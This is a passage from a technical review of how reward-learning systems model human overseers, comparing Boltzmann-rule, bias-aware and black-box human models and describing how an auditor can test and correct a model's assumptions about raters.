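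The last experiment used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the landing pad's position using overseer models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position. In all these experiments, however, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. That leaves little room for different rewards to fit the same behaviour, so the results may be too favourable for realistic problems.

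### Biases that help when the model includes them

Mistakes can also be informative. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows only which one is better, but someone who picks it 73% of the time also shows how much better it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and overconfidence about chance events, and gave the system the correct model of each. In tests on 20 small random worlds, every type of bias except an uneven response to gains and losses had some strength at which the system inferred the reward better than it did from perfectly rational people.

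In one example, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars, whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges otherwise. The system had to infer which of four possible rewards the driver had, so a uniform guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The system gave it about 50% (averaged on a log scale) when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, so the most far-sighted driver's behavior revealed almost nothing about their reward.

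The benefit disappears if the system wrongly assumes the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a small reward is nearby and a large one is further off, and a short-sighted person who can't see that far walks to the small one. A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule takes this as evidence that the far reward isn't much larger, and grows more confident each time the person repeats the walk. A system with the correct model would learn nothing about the far reward from these walks. In the random worlds, Chan and colleagues found that assuming the Boltzmann rule for a biased person could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

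An approximately correct model was often good enough. If the system knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann rule. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount rate for somebody who actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. This is encouraging after the worst-case results on discount rates, but all the people were simulated and nearly all the worlds were tiny. The system still needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it rather than just limit the damage.

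### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann rule compares the chosen option with the alternatives. Even if it perfectly describes how people choose among the options they notice, a system using it can infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options they noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A system that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

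Suppose the system initially assigns an 80% probability to the shopper wanting good value, which would make the dull packet worth 2 more to them than the flashy one. The other possibility is that they like the packaging, which would make the flashy packet worth 2 more. With β = 1, a shopper who saw both packets would buy the flashy one 12% of the time if they wanted good value and 88% of the time if they liked the packaging. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the system's probability that the shopper wants good value falls to 35%, and after two it falls to 7%. If the system had correctly modelled the shopper as seeing only the flashy packet, the purchase would have had a probability of 1 in either case, and the system's estimate would have stayed at 80%.

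Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error about the options available to the person, in simulated grid worlds where reaching the goal was worth 2. The table compares the reward a robot earned with what it would have earned if it had known the person's real options. A negative loss means the error helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best one? | Average reward lost |
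|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed options turns one error into the other and reverses its effect. The typical loss was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These occur when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot assumes all the alternatives were better. The robot then infers that the person wanted whatever was bad about their choice.

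A fifth grid world used a more realistic error. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a path must end, so they never considered a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected such a path, which led to a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in the peanuts example, the system went wrong because it assumed one option too many. Whether a longer list is safer depends on whether the person noticed the best option, which the system usually can't observe.

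### People who are still learning what they like

The models so far also assume that people know what each option is worth to them. But someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before discovering that they like thrillers best. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what a system can infer about such a person when it sees what they choose but not how much they enjoy it. The person's underlying reward is fixed, but they learn about it only by choosing.

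A system can learn which option a person likes best by assuming it is whatever they chose last, provided the person's choices improve as they learn. This means that their average shortfall per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The system doesn't need to know anything else about how they learn. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this guess is at most 1 more than the person's own total loss while learning.

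The system is not guaranteed to learn the rest of a viewer's preferences. A viewer who has watched only thrillers from the start may dislike everything else or may like everything equally, and their choices are consistent with both. This is a serious limitation in practice, because a service that has run out of thrillers needs to know what the viewer likes second best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for people who keep choosing by the Boltzmann rule while their estimates of each option approach the truth. The system counts how often they choose each option and inverts the rule to infer the options' relative values. If they choose thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies and 1.79 more than documentaries. Early exploration distorts the counts, but later choices gradually outweigh it. If the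 person learns at a typical rate, the system's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices cut it to about a tenth. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses.

These results are purely mathematical, and the system has to know β. The fixed reward is also a strong assumption, because a viewer's taste may change with what they watch.

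### Which results apply to trained reward models

None of these papers tested a trained reward model, and most of the experiments used demonstrations instead of comparisons. But the usual loss for training reward models contains an overseer model, the Bradley-Terry model with β fixed at 1, so several of the results apply to it by the same reasoning.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies in full, because a reward model with every score negated would fit the votes just as well if we assumed that raters systematically preferred worse answers. Fixing β at 1 rules this out by assumption. That assumption is surely right for most votes, but it fails in cases like the earlier length example, where a shared bias made raters prefer the worse answer.

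The reward model also has some of the Boltzmann rule's tolerance for rater mistakes. Suppose raters compare two answers to each prompt and pick the better one more than half the time. With enough votes and a flexible network, the reward model will order each pair correctly, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. The gaps between the rewards can still be the wrong size, as in the example of recipes and legal questions.

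We can apply Hong and colleagues' limit to the reward gap between two answers, but not to a neural network's weights, because many different weights produce the same scores. In the length example, A's true advantage of 0.5 should have won it 62% of the votes under the Bradley-Terry model, but it got 43%. The divergence between those vote shares is just 0.08. If we know that the true gap lies between −1 and 1, the limit on the error is about 1.1. The actual error of 0.8 was within that limit but still put the worse answer first. This kind of guarantee keeps the inferred reward near the true one but doesn't ensure that the better answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answer more likely.

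Errors about discounting and dynamics hardly matter when raters judge single finished answers, because there are no later steps to weigh. They matter when raters judge part of an agent's work and care about what it will lead to.

Comparisons also avoid most errors about the available options because, as Freedman and colleagues note, the options are simply the two items shown. However, if a rater only skims one of them, the reward model will still treat the vote as if they had considered both. The full problem returns when people volunteer feedback, such as a correction or a rewritten answer.

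Raters learn on the job too, and standard training counts their first votes as heavily as their last. The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also weights early and late choices equally, and it succeeds only because one person keeps choosing long enough for the later choices to dominate. If a labelling project keeps replacing its raters, beginners' votes remain a constant share of the data, and collecting more data won't remove the error they introduce.

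## Accuracy and data needs compared

Every explicit overseer model is partly wrong. It can still be a better choice than a black-box reward model that needs more data than anyone can collect, or that learns the wrong thing from the data it has. Only a few studies have compared the two directly, and most used simulated people.

### A merge that depends on the other driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated human-robot interaction (HRI) on a three-lane road. A robot car drives in the middle lane with a person driving behind it, and two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the person, who will slow down to avoid a collision. A robot that predicts no reaction will let the person pass first and lose time.

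The robot is given its own reward function and needs only a prediction of what the person will do. The explicit version models the person as maximising a weighted sum of five features, such as keeping away from other cars and staying in lane, and the robot infers the weights from recorded driving. In the black-box version, a neural network predicts the person's moves directly from the recent past and the robot's plan. A third method, model-free learning, learns by trial and error which actions earn the robot reward, without predicting the person's moves.

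Swamy and colleagues first trained both predictors on a person driving alone. With the explicit model, the robot merged in front of the person from the start, because the model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would make room. The network's training data contained no examples of a driver making room, so it predicted that the person would keep going, and the robot waited.

More data didn't help the ordinary versions of the network. One learned from recordings of the person near a robot car that kept a constant speed, so the person reacted only mildly. Another learned from the robot's own drives, but the robot never attempted the merge, so the data didn't include the person's response to it. The network matched the explicit model only when it learned from recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. Model-free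 learning used several orders of magnitude more data and never came close to the explicit model's performance.

The tenfold saving is therefore relative to a network trained on data that a real robot might struggle to collect. But the test also favoured the explicit model, because the simulated driver matched that model's assumptions exactly, including the unlikely one that the person knows the robot's plan.

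Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways without changing the explicit model's assumptions to match. Some drivers had blind spots or looked only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The explicit model outperformed the network on small amounts of data in every case they plotted. The network caught up in most of them with enough data, but never did better.

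The explicit model's success was partly luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, which made merging look worthwhile to a planner that considered only the next few steps. Merging wasn't the best choice over those steps, but it earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction compensated for the planner's short horizon. An auditor who checked only the robot's total reward would have approved the model despite this error.

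The explicit model also transferred better when the researchers trained both predictors on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. But several of the altered drivers were slower, which made the merge easier for a robot that already tended to attempt it.

The choice of task matters too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot approached from behind to make the person move aside, and it usually chose the right plan even when its prediction was wrong. Swamy and colleagues designed the merge so that predicting the person's reaction would matter. They expect a network to perform better in general once it has enough data of the right kind.

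### Learning a person's biases instead of assuming them

A model can also keep what a person wants separate from how they plan, but learn the planning part from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, predicting the actions the person would take given a map and a reward. To infer an unknown reward, the algorithm holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the predicted actions match what the person did.

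Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, so separating them still requires assumptions. Both of Shah and colleagues' algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also needs some tasks where the person's reward is already known, and learns the planner from those. The second instead assumes that people are close to optimal. It starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

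The tests used twelve types of simulated people in small grid worlds, with 8,000 examples of behaviour for each type. The first algorithm was given the reward in 7,000 of these examples. Six of the types were an unbiased person and people with one of five biases, and the other six were the same except that they also made random mistakes. Two of the biases made nearby rewards too tempting. "Naive" people failed to foresee the temptation and gave in, while "sophisticated" people took a longer route to avoid it. The other three biases were short-sightedness and too much or too little confidence that a move would go as intended.

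The table shows how much reward, as a percentage of the maximum, a robot would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The first column uses an exact planner that models the person as nearly perfect. The other three use neural networks.

| Simulated person | Exact planner, expects near-perfection | Network, assumes Boltzmann rule | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, starts near optimal |
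|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 98.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive about temptation | 96.1 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Unbiased, random mistakes | 8.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Overconfident, random mistakes | 8.7 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all twelve types | 71.9 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Among the networks, those that learned the planner did better on average than those that assumed one. But a network only approximates planning, which lowered scores by about ten points even for an unbiased person. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for the people who made no random mistakes. The exact planner beat both learned planners on every one of them, even though it ignored their biases. Random mistakes hurt the exact planner far more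 than biases did, cutting its score from 98.1 to 8.7 for an unbiased person. It is unclear how well an exact planner designed to expect such mistakes would have done.

Shah and colleagues also ran the second algorithm without its near-optimal starting point. For an unbiased person, it then predicted 72% of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 64% for the normal version, but the reward it inferred was worth only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of the actions and recovered 98.1% of the reward. All the accuracy figures are low because a square often has several equally good moves. The best predictor of behaviour was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted, so an auditor can't judge an overseer model only by how well it predicts feedback.

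### Psychological theory as a substitute for data

Psychologists have decades of evidence on how people choose between gambles, such as whether they prefer an even chance of winning or losing $100 to the certainty of getting nothing. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used BEAST, a theory that compares the gambles' average payoffs and adds four tendencies, including expecting the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret.

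In a 2015 competition to predict what share of people would pick each gamble, an ordinary neural network trained on the competition's small dataset had a typical error of 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues reduced the typical error to 7 points by training a network to reproduce BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 artificial problems, then training it further on the human choices.

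They also collected a much larger dataset, with 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems, to see whether the advantage would last with more data. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the network that started from BEAST had a typical error of 13 points, compared with 20 for one that started from scratch. With all the data, both had an error of 9.7 points, although starting from BEAST still made training faster. The network trained from BEAST is harder to interpret than BEAST itself, because it no longer contains four named tendencies that an auditor could dispute.

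Later work with about 10,000 pairs of gambles reached a similar result, according to Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. With the full dataset, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than every existing theory. However, a mixture of classic theories with curves fitted to the data did equally well, and reached high accuracy with far less data. One of those theories gives each gamble a probability proportional to

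exp([sum of π(p) × u(x) over the gamble's outcomes])

where x is a payoff and p its probability. The curve u describes how much a payoff is worth to people, and π describes how much weight they give to a probability. This is the Boltzmann choice rule with two unknown curves, whose shapes a neural network can learn. An auditor could plot the curves and see, for instance, whether people give small chances too much weight.

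A black box can also help improve a readable model. Ho and Griffiths describe a project that used over 10 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should hit when a collision is unavoidable. The researchers found the cases where a neural network predicted these judgements better than a simple model did, and used them to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as the network. The improved model was still readable, but few developers have that many judgements on one narrow question.

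In all this work, the payoffs were known and the task was to predict the choice. Inferring unknown values from choices is harder, and the more realistic theories often take too much computation to invert. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues point out that people judge an option partly by contrast with the others on offer. Cognitive scientists have models of this, but preference learning has had to rely on simpler, tractable ones.

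### Foundation models of human behaviour

Newer models are designed to predict behaviour in psychology experiments of all kinds. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing cognitive models, including on tasks outside its training data, but notes that such models trade interpretability for better prediction.

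Such a model doesn't have to be large. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on the same data and found that 0.6 billion parameters could be enough to match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. The larger models did clearly better on 18 unfamiliar experiments, but only three of the fourteen beat the best ordinary language model in the study. Rating an AI system's answers is unlike most laboratory tasks, so accuracy on unfamiliar experiments is probably the better guide to how well these models would predict raters.

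Critics had suspected that the models mostly continue patterns in a participant's earlier choices and ignore the task. To test this, Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw with placeholders such as "a shape". On average, the predictions became worse than random guessing, so the models had been using those details. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether Centaur's design makes it a robust predictor, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce human behaviour through a quite different process. Oh and Gobet agree that their models don't explain how people choose, but suggest using the models to estimate how predictable people are, which would show how much a readable theory still fails to capture.

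The most accurate overseer model may therefore be a black box itself. Replacing the Boltzmann rule with a model like Centaur might correct many of the rule's errors, but an auditor could no longer restate the link between feedback and values as a claim about people. It would also leave the harder half of the problem, inferring people's values, unsolved. Centaur predicts what people will do in a given situation, but inferring their values requires knowing how they would act if they wanted something else. A developer could describe different values in the prompt and compare the predictions, but would need separate evidence that the predictions matched how people with those values would act.

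Accurate models may not have to be opaque. Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as short programs, matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted models. An auditor can read such programs line by line.

### A learned human model in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) put a learned model of the person inside a system that still reasons about the person's goal. They treat help as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world for the same reward, but only the person knows the reward. In their version of the building game Minecraft, the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. Placing or removing the right block earns 1 point, and a wrong move loses 1. There are over 10^400 possible goals, whereas CLIPS chose among four gems.

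To model the person, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The researchers built eight human models, four of which are compared in the table. The first column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to people's actions when they built alone. More than 20,000 actions are possible, but most are unavailable at any given moment.

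| Human model | Probability given to people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, roughly following the Boltzmann rule | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by searching ahead | 1 in 900 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 15% | 41% |
| Imitates and searches ahead | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The two reward-maximising models built far faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind people's building pace. The last model searches for moves that earn reward while favouring those to which the imitator assigns a high probability, and it came close to people in both speed and choice of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Models of this last kind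 generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. A single parameter sets the balance between reward and imitation, so an auditor can at least read and change that part of the model.

The assistant has a neural network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to search for helpful actions. In simulations, a person needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, and the assistant built 26% of the house. The researchers also tested two assistants modelled on how developers train language models. One predicted the person's next actions, like software that autocompletes code, and the other was trained further on the recordings of the experienced helper. Each saved the person about five actions and built less than 3% of the house.

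The human model only partly explains this success. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the imitator as the human model, and after much tuning it built at most 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% with the same human model. Its main advantage was learning to predict the goal separately from deciding what to do.

Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with three helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the assistant trained on recordings 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove other wrong ones.

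The system needed only 18 recorded sessions, but it also needed a dataset of houses to train on and a simulator that could check every block. The experiment didn't include a trained reward model, so it doesn't show that an explicit approach works better than one. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they left it out because raters would have had to compare single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

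For language models, they only sketch a version, in which one language model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant completed the task. They suggest prompting a model to play the user, and possibly training it further on real chats. The further training may be important, since a 2026 study cited by Oh and Gobet found that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes the model behave less like people.

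### Getting more from each vote

Developers can also keep the trained reward model and add a small assumption about raters to make better use of their votes. A vote shows which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates the strength of a preference from cues such as how quickly the rater answered or how many raters agreed. It uses only how the cue values rank, and it compares response times only within the same rater, because some people are faster than others.

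The method ranks a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model so that stronger preferences get larger reward gaps. With gap(i) as the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one in comparison i,

P(i comes next in the ranking) = exp(gap(i)) / [sum of exp(gap) over everything not yet ranked]

An extra entry with a gap of 0 always ranks last, which pushes the other gaps above zero. Suppose a rater makes one choice quickly and another slowly. If the reward model gives the quick choice a gap of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, the probability of the ranking is 0.67 × 0.62, or 0.42, and the loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.76. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.64 in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the two losses are identical.

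On simulated choices and response times, the method matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry loss with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, the dataset with identified raters, the results depended on the cue. Using agreement among raters raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because the raters also had to answer other questions about each pair.

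The method needs 30% fewer pairs, but not necessarily fewer labels. MultiPref has four judgements of every pair, and the agreement cue depends on them. A developer who now collects one vote per pair would have to collect several to use the method, which could easily increase the total number of labels.

Extra votes are also worth less when raters overlook what matters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives each comparison its own β, which depends on how easily a rater can notice the difference. The number of votes needed to tell which answer is better is roughly proportional to

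1 / (β² × δ²)

where δ is the true reward gap. If a security flaw is ten times harder to notice than a spelling mistake of equal importance, it takes about a hundred times as many votes to detect. Giving raters more time or a better tool could therefore be much cheaper than hiring more of them. The votes alone don't reveal which comparisons need this, because a 50–50 split can mean either that the answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference.

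Uneven attention can even change the ranking when there are more than two answers. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, with β at 0.1 for A against B, 0.05 for A against C and 0.5 for B against C. A beats each of the others in 52.5% of comparisons and B beats C in 62.2%, so the majority is right for every pair. But if all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by their overall win rate, which is 54.9% for B and 52.5% for A. The model therefore wrongly ranks B first, and more votes in the same proportions would not correct the error.

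The same paper examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different language models. The votes contained cycles too large to be due to chance, so no single score per model could reproduce them. Uneven attention would explain the cycles, but so would differences in what voters want.

### When each approach wins

Explicit models have the advantage when feedback is scarce and their main assumption is right, even if the details are wrong. The driving model had many details wrong, but its assumption that people avoid collisions was correct, and that was enough to predict a reaction absent from its data. This advantage can disappear quickly. Shah and colleagues' exact planner handled all five biases but failed when people made random mistakes, so a developer has to know which errors matter before relying on such a model.

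Black-box models do better when there is plenty of data from the situations where the system will operate, and when people's behaviour is more complicated than any existing theory. For simple gambles, they began to do better at around 10,000 problems. Judgements of open-ended answers vary in many more ways, so modelling them probably takes far more data, though commercial developers may well have it. Even unlimited data doesn't help if it never shows the relevant behaviour, as with the merge, or if raters share a bias.

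Combinations of explicit and black-box models often do best. The network that started from BEAST and the Minecraft model that combined imitation with search were each more useful than either of their parts alone. But they are harder to audit than a purely explicit model, because only part of their behavior follows from a readable assumption.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison at the scale of a commercial language model. ResponseRank comes closest among these studies because it uses real votes on language-model answers, but it tests only one added assumption about raters and does not go on to train a language model with the reward model. A proper comparison would require training two language models on the same votes, one with an explicit overseer model and one without. People with more time and information than the original raters would then need to judge the results, to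 catch mistakes those raters missed.

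## Inspecting and correcting an explicit model of the overseer

If an overseer model is explicit, an auditor can list the model's assumptions about people, look for evidence against each one, and calculate how the inferred reward would change without it. The auditor can then find out whether that particular model is wrong without a full-scale comparison of explicit models and black-box reward models.

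### Reading the assumptions

The auditor starts with the model's formula or program and restates each assumption in it as a claim that evidence could contradict. Most explicit models make assumptions of the five kinds below.

| Assumption about | Example of the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | The person wants A or B | The person does things that are unlikely under both goals |
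| Options | The shopper noticed both packets of peanuts | Shoppers remember only the flashy one |
| What the rater saw | Raters think a short log hides a failure half the time | Raters who see a short log give different odds |
| β | Raters are as reliable on law as on recipes | Raters miss known errors more often in legal answers |
| Biases | Raters give length the credit it deserves | The longer of two equally good answers usually wins |

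A missing goal is hard to spot by reading the model, but it can show up in the calculated probabilities. In the earlier example, a person at a fork wants either A or B. Suppose there is also a third path, straight on, that costs 6 under either goal. With β = 1, someone who wants A goes straight on with probability 1.6%, and someone who wants B does so with probability 1.3%. If the person goes straight on, Bayes' rule gives A 55% and B 45%. This looks like ordinary uncertainty, but the probabilities before rescaling show that the step was very unlikely under both goals. One such step may be a slip, but several in a row suggest that the person wants something that isn't on the list.

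### Checking predictions and known answers

Next, the auditor compares the model's predictions with votes that the developer didn't use for fitting. Answers that the model predicts will win 73% of comparisons should win about 73% of them. If they win only 62% on legal questions, then either β is about half the assumed value for law or the reward gaps are about half as large as the model estimates. The auditor can't tell which from the votes, but knows to check β and the reward gaps for legal questions.

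This check misses any bias that affects all the votes. In the earlier length example, a model that leaves out the bias scores A 0.3 below B, although A is really 0.5 better. New votes from the same raters will keep matching this wrong ranking.

To detect such a bias, the auditor needs calibration pairs, which are comparisons whose correct result is known. Suppose raters compare equally good answers, one of which is 200 words longer, as B was. Without a length bias, the longer answer should win half the time, but in this example it wins 69% of the time. The log-odds of 69% are 0.8, which is the size of the bias. Adding 0.8 to the inferred gap of −0.3 restores the true gap of 0.5.

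A few calibration votes are not enough to establish the bias. If the longer answer wins 7 out of 10, that result is only about twice as probable with the bias as without it. If it wins 69 out of 100, the result is about 1,600 times as probable. Even with 100 votes, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2, which puts the corrected gap between 0.1 and 0.9.

The two answers don't have to be exactly equal in quality. If the longer versions were really better by 0.2, the bias would be 0.6 and the corrected gap 0.3. A would still be ahead unless the longer versions were better by more than 0.5. A bigger worry is that people who overrate long solutions in subjects like school mathematics, where known answers are easiest to find, may not overrate long medical advice by the same amount.

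### Rerunning the inference

The auditor can then change one assumption at a time and recompute. For the length example, with β = 1:

| Assumed bonus per 100 extra words | Inferred advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 |

The ranking changes at 0.15, which corresponds to the longer answer winning 57% of the equal-quality pairs. To decide which answer should rank first, the auditor therefore only has to establish that the longer answer wins clearly more than 57% of those pairs, without measuring the bias precisely.

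Changing β has less effect here. With β = 2 for all the votes, the bias is 0.4 and the corrected gap is 0.25, so A still ranks first. Resolving disagreements about length is therefore more urgent than resolving disagreements about how reliable these raters are.

Some rival assumptions change the model's form as well as its numbers. For example, raters might use length only to break ties. They would still choose the longer of two equally good answers 69% of the time, but length would matter less when one answer was plainly better, so subtracting 0.8 everywhere would overcorrect. The auditor can test this with pairs in which the better answer wins 69% of the time at equal length. If someone then pads the worse answer with 200 words, the two answers should win equally often under a constant bias, but the better answer should still win about 69% of the time if raters use length only to break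 ties.

### Setting β for each vote

Calibration pairs measure an average bias, but they don't show which individual votes it affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate this. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a classic experiment in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people then say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. A vote for the impossible answer is poor evidence of what the rater would want on reflection, and the method gives it a low β:

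β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, which comes close to either keeping a vote or discarding it.

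Setting β by the formula instead of fixing it at 1 can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a question has three votes for the biased answer, each with D = 0.5, and one for the correct answer, with D = 0.3. The best-fitting reward for the correct answer is 1.1 lower than for the biased one when β is fixed at 1, but about 2.6 higher when β is set by the formula.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 cognitive biases. They reduced each case's options to one correct and one biased answer, then generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning. The resulting model chose the correct answer in 67.6% of 2,900 new cases. Mistral-7B did so in 42.4% before this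 training and in about 1.8% after training with a fixed β.

| Labels for the correct and the biased answer | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did no better. On a smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β for questions that tend to provoke a bias, whichever answer the rater had chosen. Only 9.4% of answers were then correct, about the same as with a fixed β, compared with 54.6% when they scored the chosen answer. The trained model scored about the same as the original on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, so the correction didn't seem to do much harm elsewhere.

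These effects are large, but a program rather than human raters produced the biased labels, in a fixed proportion, and every question had a known correct answer. Real raters' biases are likely to be weaker and more mixed, and they are likely to be harder to recognise in an open-ended answer than in a choice between A and B.

Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so the results don't show how much the votes contributed. The judge, an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, could already pick out the more biased answer in 82% of pairs, and a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone might have done just as well.

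#### What an auditor can read

The formula for β is short, and an auditor can recompute the training weights with another θ or k. But the important judgement, whether a vote reflects a bias, is made by a judge that is itself a black box. The method worked only where the judge was accurate. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the share rose by at most one point.

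An auditor can still check this black box more easily than a whole reward model, because it gives one number per vote for a question that people can also answer. The auditor could read the votes with the lowest β and see whether they agree with those values. Horter and colleagues did something similar. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types that the judge systematically scored backwards, then reversed its scores for those types. These examples calibrate the judge instead of the raters. A person can read them all, though 20 examples can't measure accuracy very precisely.

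This β is also hard to read as a claim about people because it depends on which answer the rater chose, whereas β in the Boltzmann choice rule describes the rater before they choose. In the example with four votes, the fitted model gives the correct answer a 92% chance of winning if we use the β for a correct vote, and the biased answer a 47% chance if we use the β for a biased one. The two chances should add up to 100%, but they don't. The method is better understood as a way of weighting votes, which is also how its inventors describe the intuition behind it. An auditor can inspect the weights but can't test them as predictions of how often raters will choose each answer. A length bias of 0.4 per 100 words can be tested this way, because it gives a definite prediction for any pair.

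### Finding out who was paying attention

Calibration pairs are also impractical when the raters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. The platform doesn't choose the questions, so it can't slip in ones with known answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by taking the two answers from different language models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless ones should pick it about half the time:

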